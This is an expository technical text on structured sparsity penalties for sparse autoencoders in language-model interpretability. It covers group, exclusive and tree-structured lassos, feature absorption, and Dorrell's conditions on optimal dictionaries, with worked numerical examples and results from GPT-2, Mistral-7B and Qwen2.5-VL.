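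On Mistral-7B, a larger language model, SASA was compared with an SAE released by other researchers. SASA had half as many atoms, was trained on half as many tokens and used 80 active coefficients instead of 285. Its average first-letter absorption was 25.9 per cent, compared with 66.1 for the released SAE, and it preserved slightly more of the model's performance (95.1 per cent against 94.1). The released SAE is of the older ReLU type, so this result is weak evidence of how SASA compares with newer designs on that model.

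In Mistral-7B, 77 latents of the released SAE responded selectively to month names, compared with eight SASA groups. Two of those groups accounted for 67 per cent of the groups' activity, and in the dominant one the months formed a complete ring in calendar order. This is much closer to one group per circle than the earlier project came. But each group has eight atoms, so the months still take up 64 directions, nearly as many as the SAE's 77.

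Dalili and Mahdavi then intervened on Mistral-7B, using prompts that give a sentence mentioning a month and then repeat it up to the month. Removing the activation vector's component in the selected group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86 to 41 per cent. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. When the prompts mentioned an unrelated object instead, adding the group's average vector for months at double strength raised the probability from 6 to 79 per cent. The results for weekdays were similar.

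The model therefore uses these subspaces. But the interventions removed or added months as a whole and did not move the activation from one month to another within the group, so they do not test whether the model uses the group's internal ring. They also do not settle whether a group holds one multi-dimensional feature. One of SASA's groups in GPT-2 responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six dimensions. This group could hold a single feature for calendar time, or several smaller features that share the group because six dimensions have room for them.

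## Exclusive lasso and features that exclude one another

A single word seldom means both Monday and Tuesday, so if an SAE has a latent for each weekday, usually at most one of them should be active. The group lasso suits these latents badly because once one member of a group is active, activating a second adds little to the penalty. The *exclusive lasso* instead adds a large penalty for activating a second member.

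### Competition within a group

The exclusive lasso minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2} \sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g} |z_i|\Big)^2 ,$$

so the penalty adds up the absolute coefficients in each group and squares the total. Zhou, Jin and Hoi (2010), in *Exclusive Lasso for Multi-task Feature Selection*, introduced it for cases where the variables in a group compete instead of varying together, and tested it on sorting documents into categories. Kong, Fujimaki and colleagues (2014), in *Exclusive Feature Learning on Arbitrary Structures via $\ell_{1,2}$-norm*, extended it to groups that overlap.

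Suppose that exactly two units are active, each with a coefficient of 2. Leaving out $\lambda$ and the factor of one half, the three penalties are:

| Penalty | Both units in one group | Units in different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 4 | 4 |
| Group lasso | 2.83 | 4 |
| Exclusive lasso | 16 | 8 |

Only comparisons within a row mean anything, since squaring changes the scale. Of the three, only the exclusive lasso favours separating the units.

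With orthonormal atoms, the solution is a form of soft thresholding,

$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(\beta_i)\,\max\big(|\beta_i| - \lambda \|z_g\|_1,\, 0\big),$$

where $\beta_i$ is again the inner product of atom $i$ with $x$. The threshold is no longer fixed but grows with the total activity of the group. For $\beta_g = (3, 1.4)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the solution is $(1.5, 0)$, because the first unit's activity raises the threshold to 1.5. The ordinary lasso would return $(2, 0.4)$.

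This competition can leave more than one unit active. For $\beta_g = (3, 2)$, the solution is $(1.33, 0.33)$. The weaker of two units drops out only if its inner product is at most $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ times the stronger one's. Removing a unit whose inner product is 90 per cent of the stronger one's requires $\lambda = 9$, which also shrinks the stronger unit to a tenth of its size.

### Guarantees for groups that are all active

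Campbell and Allen (2015), in *Within Group Variable Selection through the Exclusive Lasso*, worked out the statistical theory for regression. They wanted to select at least one variable from every group. In their main application, the chemist knows that a spectrum contains 33 particular molecules, each at one of 11 possible positions. Each molecule's possible positions form a group, so one position in each group should be active.

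They proved that the method's predictions approach the true ones as the number of observations $n$ grows. The proof assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise, variables whose values never exceed some $M$, and a bound $K$ on the penalty of the true coefficients. For $p$ variables in $G$ groups, the larger part of the error bound is

$$8\,(K + G)^2 M^2 \sqrt{\frac{2p \ln(2p^2)}{n}} .$$

The coefficients themselves converge only if no combination of the variables has a variance close to zero. Neither result shows that the method selects the right variables.

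When the data are a single activation vector, each dimension counts as one observation. With 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, the square root is about 13.6, and the bound is then more than 100 times the largest error an all-zero code could make under the same assumptions. The bound is therefore uninformative for an overcomplete dictionary of this size.

Campbell and Allen also simulated data with 100 observations and five groups of 20 variables, with one active variable per group. When variables were strongly correlated both within and between groups, an exclusive lasso strong enough to leave one variable per group found an average of 2.18 of the five active variables, compared with 2.16 for the lasso. A milder exclusive lasso, followed by keeping only the largest coefficient in each group, found 3.76, compared with 1.76 for the lasso with similar trimming. The exclusive lasso's advantage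 was therefore largest when it was combined with trimming.

*Exclusive Group Lasso for Structured Variable Selection* (Gregoratti, Mestre and Buelga, 2021) proves that the method can recover the correct support and signs, even with more atoms than dimensions. The theorem requires well-conditioned active atoms, limited overlap between active and inactive atoms, and a number of groups that grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. Every group must also contain active atoms, in roughly comparable numbers. If 40 of 4,096 latents are active, there can be at most 40 groups, with about 100 latents in each, so a group of seven weekday latents would be far too small.

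Even where the theorem applies, the penalty may add little. If every group has the same total activity, the threshold is the same for every atom, and the exclusive lasso selects atoms just as the ordinary lasso does. Gregoratti and colleagues simulated this case, with two coefficients of 1 in each of ten groups. The exclusive lasso did at least as well as the lasso, but they had expected no major gain, because they consider the structure hardly more restrictive than plain sparsity.

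Signal-processing theorists study a closely related model called *sparsity in levels*, which sets a separate limit on the number of active atoms in each group. With a limit of one, at most one atom in a group can be active, and the group can also be empty. *Compressed sensing with local structure* (2016) proves that plain $\ell_1$ minimisation recovers such codes, without an exclusive penalty, for certain randomly sampled measurement matrices. The proof uses a version of the restricted isometry property that takes the groups into account. *On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of compressed sensing* (2014) shows that this condition becomes stricter as the number of groups rises. An engineer can choose a measurement matrix that meets the condition, whereas an SAE's dictionary is learned during training.

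### An active unit in every group

The guarantees for the exclusive lasso assume that no group is empty because the penalty almost never leaves one empty. If only one unit in a group is active, with activity $z$, the group's penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} z^2$. Its slope at zero is zero, so moving $z$ slightly away from zero adds almost no penalty. In Gregoratti and colleagues' analysis, a group can stay off only if each of its atoms is exactly orthogonal to the residual. This practically never happens when there is noise or interference.

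Most families of concepts, however, are absent from most text. Suppose that 4,096 latents form 512 groups of eight. The exclusive lasso would keep at least one latent in each group active on practically every token, making at least 512 in total, compared with about 40 in a typical SAE. The average latent would be active on at least 12.5 per cent of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) classes a latent as dense above 10 per cent.

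Requiring non-negative codes helps only slightly. An empty group can then stay off if all its inner products with the residual are zero or negative. If interference is equally likely to have either sign and is independent across the group's eight atoms, this happens with probability 1/256, so about 510 of the 512 groups would still be active.

Adding an ordinary $\ell_1$ term is more effective. The extra penalty $\alpha\|z\|_1$ raises the threshold to $\alpha + \lambda\|z_g\|_1$, so an empty group stays empty unless one of its inner products exceeds $\alpha$. However, it also shrinks the coefficients more. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, an inner product of 3 gives a coefficient of 1.25 instead of 1.5.

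A gate that selects whole groups, like SASA's, avoids that extra shrinkage. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes the block-sparse featurizer, which has the same kind of gate and leaves the code dense inside the selected groups. An exclusive penalty could then act only within those groups, where the analyst wants at least one active unit.

A simpler alternative keeps only the largest pre-activation in each group and then applies TopK to those that remain. Suppose latents 1 and 2 form one group, latents 3 and 4 form another, and the pre-activations are $(3, 2.5, 1, 0.2)$. With $k = 2$, ordinary TopK returns $(3, 2.5, 0, 0)$, whereas selecting within groups first gives $(3, 0, 1, 0)$.

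Some theory supports this kind of selection. *The benefits of acting locally* (2020) proves recovery guarantees for algorithms that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients in each group, but these algorithms are iterative, unlike an SAE's encoder. A hard rule also cannot represent two members of a group that occur together, and a latent that is never selected may stay dead.

### Whether exclusive features need a special penalty

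Ordinary dictionary learning may handle exclusive features well enough. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that dictionary learning keeps mutually exclusive categories stable if their atoms are orthogonal, or if each category is absent from at least half of the data. Weekdays easily meet the second condition. Stability means only that small changes to a correct solution do not lower the loss, so training may still fail to find that solution.

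Similar atoms do not by themselves make the penalty necessary either. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.9 and only the first is present, with a strength of 3. At $\lambda = 1$, the lasso returns $(2, 0)$ and the exclusive lasso returns $(1.5, 0)$, so both select only the first atom. A one-pass encoder whose weights equal the atoms computes pre-activations of 3 and 2.7 and may activate both latents. A rule that allows only one of them to be active would help here, because the encoder has no competition between latents.

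The penalty can also do harm if the groups are wrong. If a group contains both a general latent for words beginning with S and a specific one for "short", the penalty discourages them from firing together and so encourages absorption. Finding the right groups is difficult because rare latents seldom fire together anyway. Two independent latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 fire together on one in 100 million, so a lack of overlap is little evidence that they exclude one another.

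Dorrell's analysis also reveals an exclusive lasso inside the ordinary objective, with a different kind of group. If the lengths of the atoms are free, one can replace the usual $\ell_1$ cost of latent $i$ by a constant times

$$\|D_i\|_2^2 + \Big(\sum_n |z_i^{(n)}|\Big)^2 ,$$

where $n$ runs over all the data vectors. The best balance between the atom's length and its coefficients makes the two terms equal. Their sum is then twice the atom's length times the latent's total activity, which is the ordinary cost up to a constant. In this version, data vectors compete for a latent, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' version the members of a group compete to explain the data.

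### An experiment with regions of images

No one appears to have published a test of the exclusive lasso on groups of language-model latents. The nearest experiment, from July 2026, makes parts of an image compete for each latent. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained TopK SAEs on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which processes images and text. Each SAE had 114,688 latents, with up to 256 active on each image patch or text token.

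Liao and colleagues first divided every image into 20 regions, grouping patches that were close together and that the model's attention linked strongly. They then added two penalties to the training loss:

- The exclusive penalty applies to each latent separately. It measures the latent's activity in each region by a Euclidean norm, adds up the regions and squares the total.
- The group penalty applies to each region separately and adds up the same norms over all latents.

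Both penalties depend only on whether a latent is active, which avoids shrinkage. A latent active on four patches of one region has an exclusive penalty of $(\sqrt4)^2 = 4$. If the four patches lie in four different regions, the penalty is $(1+1+1+1)^2 = 16$. This discourages a latent for hats from also firing on a dark suit elsewhere in the picture. The group penalty favors sharing latents between patches in the same region, since one latent active on four patches gives a penalty of 2, while four latents active on one patch each give 4.

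The groups are therefore sets of patches, not latents. The exclusive penalty does not stop the latents for "cat" and "dog" from firing on the same patch, so the experiment does not test whether the penalty can separate alternative concepts. The experiment also avoids the problem of empty groups, because a latent that is off throughout an image incurs no penalty, and TopK, rather than the penalty, keeps most latents off.

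For each active latent, Liao and colleagues found the region that best matched the patches where it fired. They measured the overlap as the number of patches in both, divided by the number in either. On layer 15, the average overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The SAEs used between 180 and 215 active latents instead of 256 and still explained more than 99 per cent of the variance. But the regions came from the same clustering that defined the penalties, so the higher overlap mainly confirms that training optimised its objective.

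A more independent measure used a separate image-and-text model to score whether the examples that activate a latent resemble one another. For latents that respond to both images and text, the image and text scores both improved on every layer. On layer 15, their image score rose from 0.492 to 0.518, but their share of all latents fell from 68 to 40 per cent. The share of latents that responded only to images rose from 27 to 58 per cent on that layer, and their score fell from 0.479 to 0.441. Averaged over both kinds, the image score rose on layer 5 but fell on the other three layers.

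Liao and colleagues also tested the penalties separately. Besides the overlap with regions, they measured how far patches in the same region activated the same latents:

| Penalties | Overlap with regions | Agreement within regions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive penalty accounts for the whole gain in overlap, but it more than halves the agreement within regions. Adding the group penalty restores some of that agreement, but not to the level of the ordinary SAE. Part of the gain in overlap may come from having fewer active latents, since the comparison did not include an ordinary TopK SAE limited to about 200 active latents.

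In one photograph, the new SAE had latents that distinguished individual people, while the ordinary SAE had only a latent for people in general. Liao and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the finer latents may be a case of feature splitting caused by the exclusive penalty, which is high for a general latent whenever its concept appears in several regions.

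## Nested features under an unstructured sparsity penalty

Every labrador is a dog, so a feature for labradors (the *child*) is active only when a feature for dogs (the *parent*) is active too. Nested features differ in this way from features for weekdays, which exclude one another. The ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty discourages the parent and child from being active together, which causes absorption even when both features are linear and sparse.

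### From the penalty to absorption

Let the dog feature be the direction $(1, 0)$ and the labrador feature $(0, 1)$, each with strength 1. A token about a labrador gives the data vector $(1, 1)$, a token about any other dog gives $(1, 0)$, and no token gives $(0, 1)$. Absorption follows in three steps:

1. As in the earlier example of a surplus atom, a diagonal atom $(0.71, 0.71)$ reproduces the labrador token by itself, at an $\ell_1$ penalty of 1.41 instead of 2.
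2. Tokens about other dogs use the dog atom as before, at a penalty of 1.
3. Only a token with the labrador direction alone would need the original labrador atom, and there are none, so the diagonal atom can replace it.

The dog latent now fires only on dogs that are not labradors. Its atom is still exactly the dog direction, so an analyst who looks only at the atom will find nothing wrong. If a fifth of the dog tokens are about labradors, the latent detects dogs with a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.8. Switching off the labrador latent removes the dog direction as well as the labrador direction.

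A one-pass ReLU encoder can produce these codes. Encoder weights of $(1, -1)$ turn the dog latent on for other dogs and off for labradors, and weights of $(0, 1.41)$ turn the labrador latent on only for labradors. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) describes the need for inhibitory weights like the $-1$ here, in a hypothetical case where an SAE uses one latent for a combination of features and leaves another feature out.

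For this pair, absorption is exactly optimal when there is no bias, however common labradors are and whatever the value of $\lambda$. To produce a vector of length 1.41 from atoms of length one, the coefficients must add up to at least 1.41, and the absorbing dictionary reaches the minimum sum on every token.

If the strengths vary, absorption becomes partial. Suppose both strengths range independently from 1 to 2. Among pairs of atoms that reproduce all the data with non-negative codes, the pair with the lowest sparsity penalty lies along the two edges of the data, at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$. The dog latent's value is the strength of "dog" minus half the strength of "labrador", so it is 0.5 on the token $(1, 1)$ and zero on $(1, 2)$. The second atom's cosine with the labrador direction is 0.89, just below the 0.9 cutoff in Plascencia's experiment, which found no merges.

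A few exceptions to the hierarchy do not prevent merging either. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the atom $(0.71, 0.71)$ still gives a lower total loss than the true labrador atom if tokens with both features outnumber tokens with "labrador" alone by more than about four to one. Levine poses the general case, with many overlapping features and noisy data, as an open problem.

### Absorption in trained autoencoders

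In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem and gave the first systematic account of it. They began with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one present in 25 per cent of the data and the others in 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned all of them perfectly. They then made one of the rare features occur only with the common one, still in 5 per cent of the data. The SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still learned the other two features correctly.

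"A is for Absorption" studies Gemma-2-2B using a property with a known answer, the first letter of a token. It trains a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activations and finds the SAE latent that best matches each classifier. In one released SAE with about 16,000 latents, the latent for S had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on the token "short", where a latent for that word activated instead.

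The atom for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Of all the latents active on "short", this one had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S over other letters. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from its atom, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore used information in the atom that the label "short" does not suggest.

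They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. The released Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, so absorption also occurs without an $\ell_1$ penalty. A penalty that counts active latents is likewise lower for one latent than for two. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2, newer designs still had the problem.

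Absorption is the reverse of hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found in SAEs with too few latents. In hedging, the parent's atom includes part of the child, which lowers the reconstruction error, whereas in absorption the child's atom includes the parent, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Adding latents reduces hedging but does not remove the incentive for absorption.

### A condition on optimal dictionaries

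Dorrell derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy and that nested latents violate. The condition applies to $\ell_1$ dictionary learning with non-negative codes, unit-length atoms and a bias vector added to every reconstruction. For a single pair of latents, Dorrell obtains the condition by working out when a small amount of absorption lowers the loss.

Let $d$ be the dog latent and $j$ the labrador latent, with an angle $\theta_{dj}$ between their atoms, and let $\bar z_j$ be the average activity of latent $j$ over the data. Add a small multiple $\epsilon$ of atom $d$ to atom $j$, and adjust the codes so that no reconstruction changes:

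1. Atom $j$ now supplies part of what atom $d$ used to supply, so $z_d$ falls by $\epsilon z_j$. This saves $\epsilon \bar z_j$ on average.
2. Scaling atom $j$ back to length one raises its coefficients, which costs $\epsilon \bar z_j \cos\theta_{dj}$.
3. Where latent $d$ was already off, its coefficient would become negative. To prevent this, raise $z_d$ by a constant on all the data and let the bias cancel the effect. The constant has to be $\epsilon$ times the largest value of $z_j$ while latent $d$ is off.

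The change therefore fails to lower the cost only if

$$1 - \cos\theta_{dj} \;\le\; \frac{\max\{\, z_j^{(n)} : z_d^{(n)} = 0 \,\}}{\bar z_j} .$$

In words, when one latent is off, the other must still reach a high enough value relative to its own average. Dorrell's full condition treats all the latents together:

$$\big(1 - \cos\theta_{d1}, \ldots, 1 - \cos\theta_{dp}\big) \in \mathrm{conv}\left\{ \Big(\frac{z_1^{(n)}}{\bar z_1}, \ldots, \frac{z_p^{(n)}}{\bar z_p}\Big) : z_d^{(n)} = 0 \right\} .$$

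Here conv denotes the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the listed vectors. The condition must hold for every latent $d$.

Independent sparse features easily satisfy the pairwise condition. If a feature has strength 1 and is present in 5 per cent of the data, its average is 0.05. It still reaches 1 when the other feature is off, so the right side of the condition is 20, while the left side is at most 2. The condition also helps explain the earlier result that mutually exclusive features can be stable. A latent for cats is active only when the latent for dogs is off, so it covers its whole range in those cases.

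A strictly nested child feature fails this condition unless its atom is identical to its parent's. For example, the labrador latent is always off when the dog latent is off, so the right side is zero. Absorption restores the condition by turning the pair into two exclusive categories, labradors and other dogs. Splitting "dog" into a separate latent for each breed also restores it. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the parent latent covers only the cases that the specific latents don't.

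The argument follows Gribonval and Schnass's analysis of square dictionaries. Their condition also relates the angles between atoms to the values that the other coefficients take when one coefficient is zero. Dorrell's version allows overcomplete dictionaries, non-negative codes and reconstruction error. It assumes nothing about how the data arose, unlike Gribonval and Schnass's sample-size result, so it suits network activations better. But it is only a necessary condition, so a dictionary can satisfy it and still be far from the optimum.

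### Wider dictionaries and one atom per ray

The incentive to split applies to combinations of perpendicular features as well as to breeds of dog. If a token contains $k$ such features, each of strength 1, the sparsity penalty is $k$ with separate atoms but only $\sqrt{k}$ with a single atom for that exact combination. For 40 features, the penalties are 40 and about 6.3. In a small dictionary such an atom would be wasteful, because only tokens with that combination can use it fully. As the dictionary grows, it becomes worthwhile to assign atoms to rarer and rarer combinations.

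Dorrell shows that, with unlimited atoms, an optimal code needs at most one active latent per data vector. Data vectors can share an atom if they lie on the same ray (a half-line starting at the bias vector), and vectors within distance $\lambda$ of the bias need no atom. The smallest dictionary that reaches the best possible loss therefore has one atom for each ray that contains a vector farther than $\lambda$ from the bias. In a test on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, a dictionary with 30 available atoms used only four, one for each arm.

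Dorrell also gives a test for when splitting can stop. If a solution is a local optimum and its reconstruction error has length at most $\lambda$ for every data vector, then it is the global optimum and adding atoms cannot improve it. Dictionaries for language models are far from meeting this condition, because activations point in an enormous number of directions. The circles in the earlier argument about the $\ell_1$ penalty are a special case in which every point lies on a different ray.

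A small SAE may have one latent for text in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), while a larger one has separate latents for the letters and the digits. This split would lower the larger SAE's loss even if the network had a general base64 feature, so the general latent's disappearance does not show that the network lacks one.

### Opposed pairs of dense latents

The same geometry explains some latents that are active too often to count as sparse. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2, Sun and colleagues found latents that fire on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens and come in pairs with opposite atoms. The pairs disappeared when the activation function allowed negative coefficients.

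Dorrell solves the case of a single number that varies across the data. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the best bias is the median. If the number takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often, the bias is 3. One latent then covers the values above 3 and an opposite latent covers the values below, for an average penalty of 1.2. With a bias of 1, a single latent would be enough, but the average penalty would be 2. A cluster of extreme values does not justify a third latent, because those values lie on the same ray as the milder ones.

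If a variable is at its minimum more than half the time, its median equals its minimum and one latent is enough. An opposed pair therefore appears only for a variable that is active more than half the time, and each member of the pair fires on at most half the data. This matches the upper limit that Sun and colleagues observed. An analyst who finds such a pair may be looking at a single signed variable that was split in two because codes cannot be negative.

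### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

Dorrell's analysis also constrains the reconstruction error. Suppose the error contains a missing feature with direction $u$, and let $\bar s$ be the feature's activity minus its mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that activity. Then, for every latent $d$, $-\cos(D_d, u)$ must lie between the minimum and maximum values that $\lambda \bar s/\sigma^2$ takes while latent $d$ is off.

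A feature that varies freely while each latent is off can satisfy this condition, so an optimal SAE may leave out a real, independent feature. A larger $\lambda$ widens the permitted range. But if the missing feature is a child of an existing latent, as "labrador" is of "dog", it is always zero when the parent is off. The range then shrinks to a single value, and a perpendicular labrador direction cannot remain in the error unchanged. The dog atom has to take on some of it, much as in the hedging experiments. The error of a well-trained SAE is therefore a better place to look for independent features than for missing children.

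### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On about 65,000 tokens from the same collection, roughly 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5 per cent of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 per cent gave 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again without a violation. A partial search of larger sets, of up to 100 latents each, also found none.

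Dorrell then applied the same SAE to other layers, on the same text:

| Layer | Variance not explained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, in ordinary prose one latent responds to stray spaces and another to islands and beaches, and the two never fired together on the web pages. In Python code, the first fires on all indentation and the second only inside nested indentation, so the second becomes a child of the first. This hierarchy comes from using the SAE on unfamiliar data and does not show how GPT-2 organises concepts such as beaches.

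The violations show that the condition is not trivially satisfied, and checking for them gives a quick warning that an SAE no longer fits its data. Passing is much less informative. If a latent is active at a steady strength on 1 per cent of tokens, a single activation at 2 per cent of that strength, with the other latent off, is enough to pass at any angle. The pairwise test therefore detects little besides strict nesting, and one noisy activation can hide even that. The test also left out the rarest latents, which are the majority in this SAE and probably include many of the most specific ones.

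The result fits the theory, which predicts that an SAE will not keep strictly nested latents on its training data. But it cannot show whether GPT-2 has nested features, because absorption and splitting would remove the nesting from the SAE's latents even if GPT-2's features were nested.

### Whether training reaches these optima

Dorrell's results describe the best solutions to the dictionary-learning objective. Trained SAEs may not reach those solutions, because one-pass encoders and training both have known limits.

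One measurement on the GPT-2 SAE seems to answer the objection only in part. At an optimum, the reconstruction error has an inner product of exactly $\lambda$ with every active atom. The training settings imply a typical $\lambda$ of 2.32, and Dorrell measured a median inner product of 2.38. But training the encoder's biases pushes the average inner product towards $\lambda$ even if the individual codes are poor. The close match is therefore much stronger evidence that training had settled than that it had settled at an optimum.

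The objection is weaker for absorption than for the other predictions. When the parent and child are perpendicular, a ReLU encoder can represent the absorbing solution exactly, and Chanin and colleagues' small SAE found it by ordinary training. Their language-model SAEs showed the same pattern, even though they may not have been optimal. A ReLU encoder can also reach the optimum for opposed pairs in Dorrell's one-variable case. The limit of one atom per ray is further from practice, since it assumes more atoms than anyone would train and an encoder that can choose correctly among them.

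Better optimisation would not prevent absorption. Given the true dog and labrador atoms, an $\ell_1$ solver with a small $\lambda$ activates both on a labrador token, so code recovery succeeds. But if the solver also learns the dictionary, the absorbing atoms give a lower objective value than the true ones, and a more accurate solver will find them more reliably. To give the true pair the lower value, one has to change the objective, for example by building the hierarchy into the penalty.

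## Tree-structured sparsity and hierarchies of features

The classical way to build a hierarchy into the penalty is to arrange the atoms in a tree and let an atom be active only if its parent is. With "dog" as the parent of "labrador", a code may use neither atom, "dog" alone or both, but not "labrador" alone. The same pattern appears in signal processing with *wavelets*, short ripples of different widths. A jump in a signal gives large coefficients to a wide ripple and to each narrower ripple at the same place, so the active atoms form a branch that reaches the root.

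### A norm built from subtrees

The same rule can run in the other direction: if an atom is off, all its descendants are off too. Zhao and colleagues used this form to design a penalty in 2009, and Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, found a fast way to minimise it. Each atom forms a group $g$ together with all its descendants, and the penalty is

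$$\Omega(z) = \sum_g \omega_g \,\|z_g\| .$$

The weights $\omega_g$ are positive, and the norm is either the Euclidean length or the largest absolute value. This is a group lasso with nested groups. It sets entire groups to zero, which removes whole subtrees, so the remaining atoms are all connected to a root. For "dog" and "labrador" alone, the penalty with unit weights is $\sqrt{z_{\text{dog}}^2 + z_{\text{lab}}^2} + |z_{\text{lab}}|$.

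When the atoms are orthonormal, a single pass from the leaves to the root finds the exact solution:

1. Start with the inner products of the atoms with the data vector.
2. Take a group whose smaller subgroups are already done. Shorten its vector by $\lambda\omega_g$, or set it to zero if it is shorter than that.
3. Continue upwards until the root's group is done.

Suppose a parent has an inner product of 2 and its two children have 3 and 0.8, with $\lambda = 1$ and unit weights. The children shrink to 2 and 0. The whole group is now $(2, 2, 0)$, with length 2.83, and shortening it by 1 gives $(1.29, 1.29, 0)$. The pass never needs to revisit the children, because shortening the larger group multiplies all its coefficients by the same factor and leaves the direction of each smaller group unchanged. For overlapping atoms, this pass replaces soft thresholding inside ISTA or FISTA. On an image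 with 262,144 coefficients, it took 0.013 seconds, seven or eight times as long as the unstructured methods.

The rule allows a parent to be barely active while its child is strongly active. If the parent's inner product is 0.1 and its only child's is 3, the solution is about 0.05 for the parent and 1 for the child. Non-negative codes can break the rule, as Jenatton and colleagues warn. With inner products of $-0.5$ and 3, the parent becomes zero while the child stays active at 1. Most SAEs have non-negative codes, so adding this norm to their loss would not be enough to enforce the hierarchy.

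### Results on images and text

Jenatton and colleagues first tested the tree norm with fixed wavelet dictionaries on 12 photographs with added noise. At a medium noise level, it reduced the error by roughly a fifth compared with the $\ell_1$ penalty.

They then learned dictionaries from 50,000 patches of natural images, each 8 × 8 pixels. They fixed the shape of the tree in advance and let training fill in the atoms. To test the dictionaries, they deleted pixels from new patches and reconstructed them from the rest:

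| Missing pixels | Flat dictionary, error × 100 | Tree dictionary, error × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3 | 18.6 |
| 70% | 36.7 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 72.1 | 65.9 |

The tree helped most when the data contained the least information, as we would expect if it encoded useful prior knowledge. Smooth patterns often appeared near the root and fine ones near the leaves.

On text, the tree structure made the dictionary easier to read. Jenatton and colleagues learned a tree of 13 topics from the papers of a machine-learning conference, with common function words at the root and subjects such as neuroscience further down. But when they used the codes to classify newsgroup posts, tree-structured and flat dictionaries were about equally accurate.

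They point out that learned atoms have to fit whatever tree the analyst imposes, and consider this an advantage over imposing a tree on fixed variables. This is also a reason for caution in interpretability, because a tidy tree of latents may come from the penalty rather than the network.

### Fewer measurements for tree-sparse signals

Tree structure helps in theory mainly because it leaves fewer supports to tell apart. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) studied how many random measurements an algorithm needs to recover a signal with $k$ active wavelets out of $p$. Each measurement is a random weighted sum, so the number of measurements corresponds to the number of dimensions $m$. If the active wavelets form a connected subtree, $m$ only has to grow in proportion to $k$, rather than $k \log(p/k)$ as in ordinary sparse recovery.

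Baraniuk and colleagues show that a binary tree of 4,096 atoms has at most about $10^{24}$ subtrees with 40 nodes, compared with more than $10^{96}$ unrestricted supports of the same size. Their algorithm modifies an ordinary greedy method to keep the best subtree of size $k$ instead of the $k$ largest coefficients. In simulations with signals of length 1,024, it recovered the signal almost perfectly from $3k$ measurements, compared with $5k$ for the unmodified method. *Quantitative recovery conditions for tree-based compressed sensing* (2016) reviews later guarantees, including some for algorithms that find the best subtree only approximately.

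These results assume that the tree and the atoms are known. If the signal only roughly fits the tree, the guarantee weakens gradually, but for an arbitrary signal the method needs as many measurements as ordinary recovery.

The gain also depends on the tree being narrow. Concepts in a language model may form something like a wide, shallow forest. If 4,096 atoms form 512 parents with seven children each, there are more than $10^{52}$ ways to activate 20 parents with one child each. That is far fewer than $10^{96}$, but the number of measurements needed depends on the logarithm of this count, which falls only by about half.

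### The cost of a combined atom

A tree norm might be expected to remove the incentive for absorption that a flat penalty creates, but it does so only if the dictionary has no room to spare. Take the earlier labrador token $(1, 1)$, with "dog" at $(1, 0)$, "labrador" at $(0, 1)$ and the combined atom at $(0.71, 0.71)$. With unit weights and Euclidean norms, the penalties are:

| Code for the labrador token | $\ell_1$ penalty | Tree norm |
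|---|---|---|
| "Dog" plus its child "labrador" | 2 | 2.41 |
| Combined atom in the child's place | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Combined atom as a separate root | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If the combined atom takes the child's place in the tree, it counts twice, once in its own group and once in its parent's, so the correct code has a lower penalty. If the combined atom is a separate root, it counts only once, and using it alone has a lower penalty than the correct code. "Dog" then stays off on labradors, which is absorption. This lowers the penalty by 1 relative to the correct code, compared with 0.59 under the $\ell_1$ penalty, so the tree norm favors absorption more than the flat penalty does when a spare root is available.

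Changing the group weights doesn't solve the problem. If the "dog" group has weight $\omega_d$ and the "labrador" group $\omega_l$, the correct code has a penalty of $1.41\,\omega_d + \omega_l$, while a spare root with the same weight as "dog" has a penalty of $1.41\,\omega_d$. The correct code therefore has the higher penalty for any positive $\omega_l$, and the two are equal only when $\omega_l$ is zero. Spare roots could be given a larger weight, but every unrelated feature also needs a root and would get the same larger weight. Putting all the atoms under one common root doesn't help either, because the combined atom can become a sibling of "dog" and still reduce the penalty by 1.

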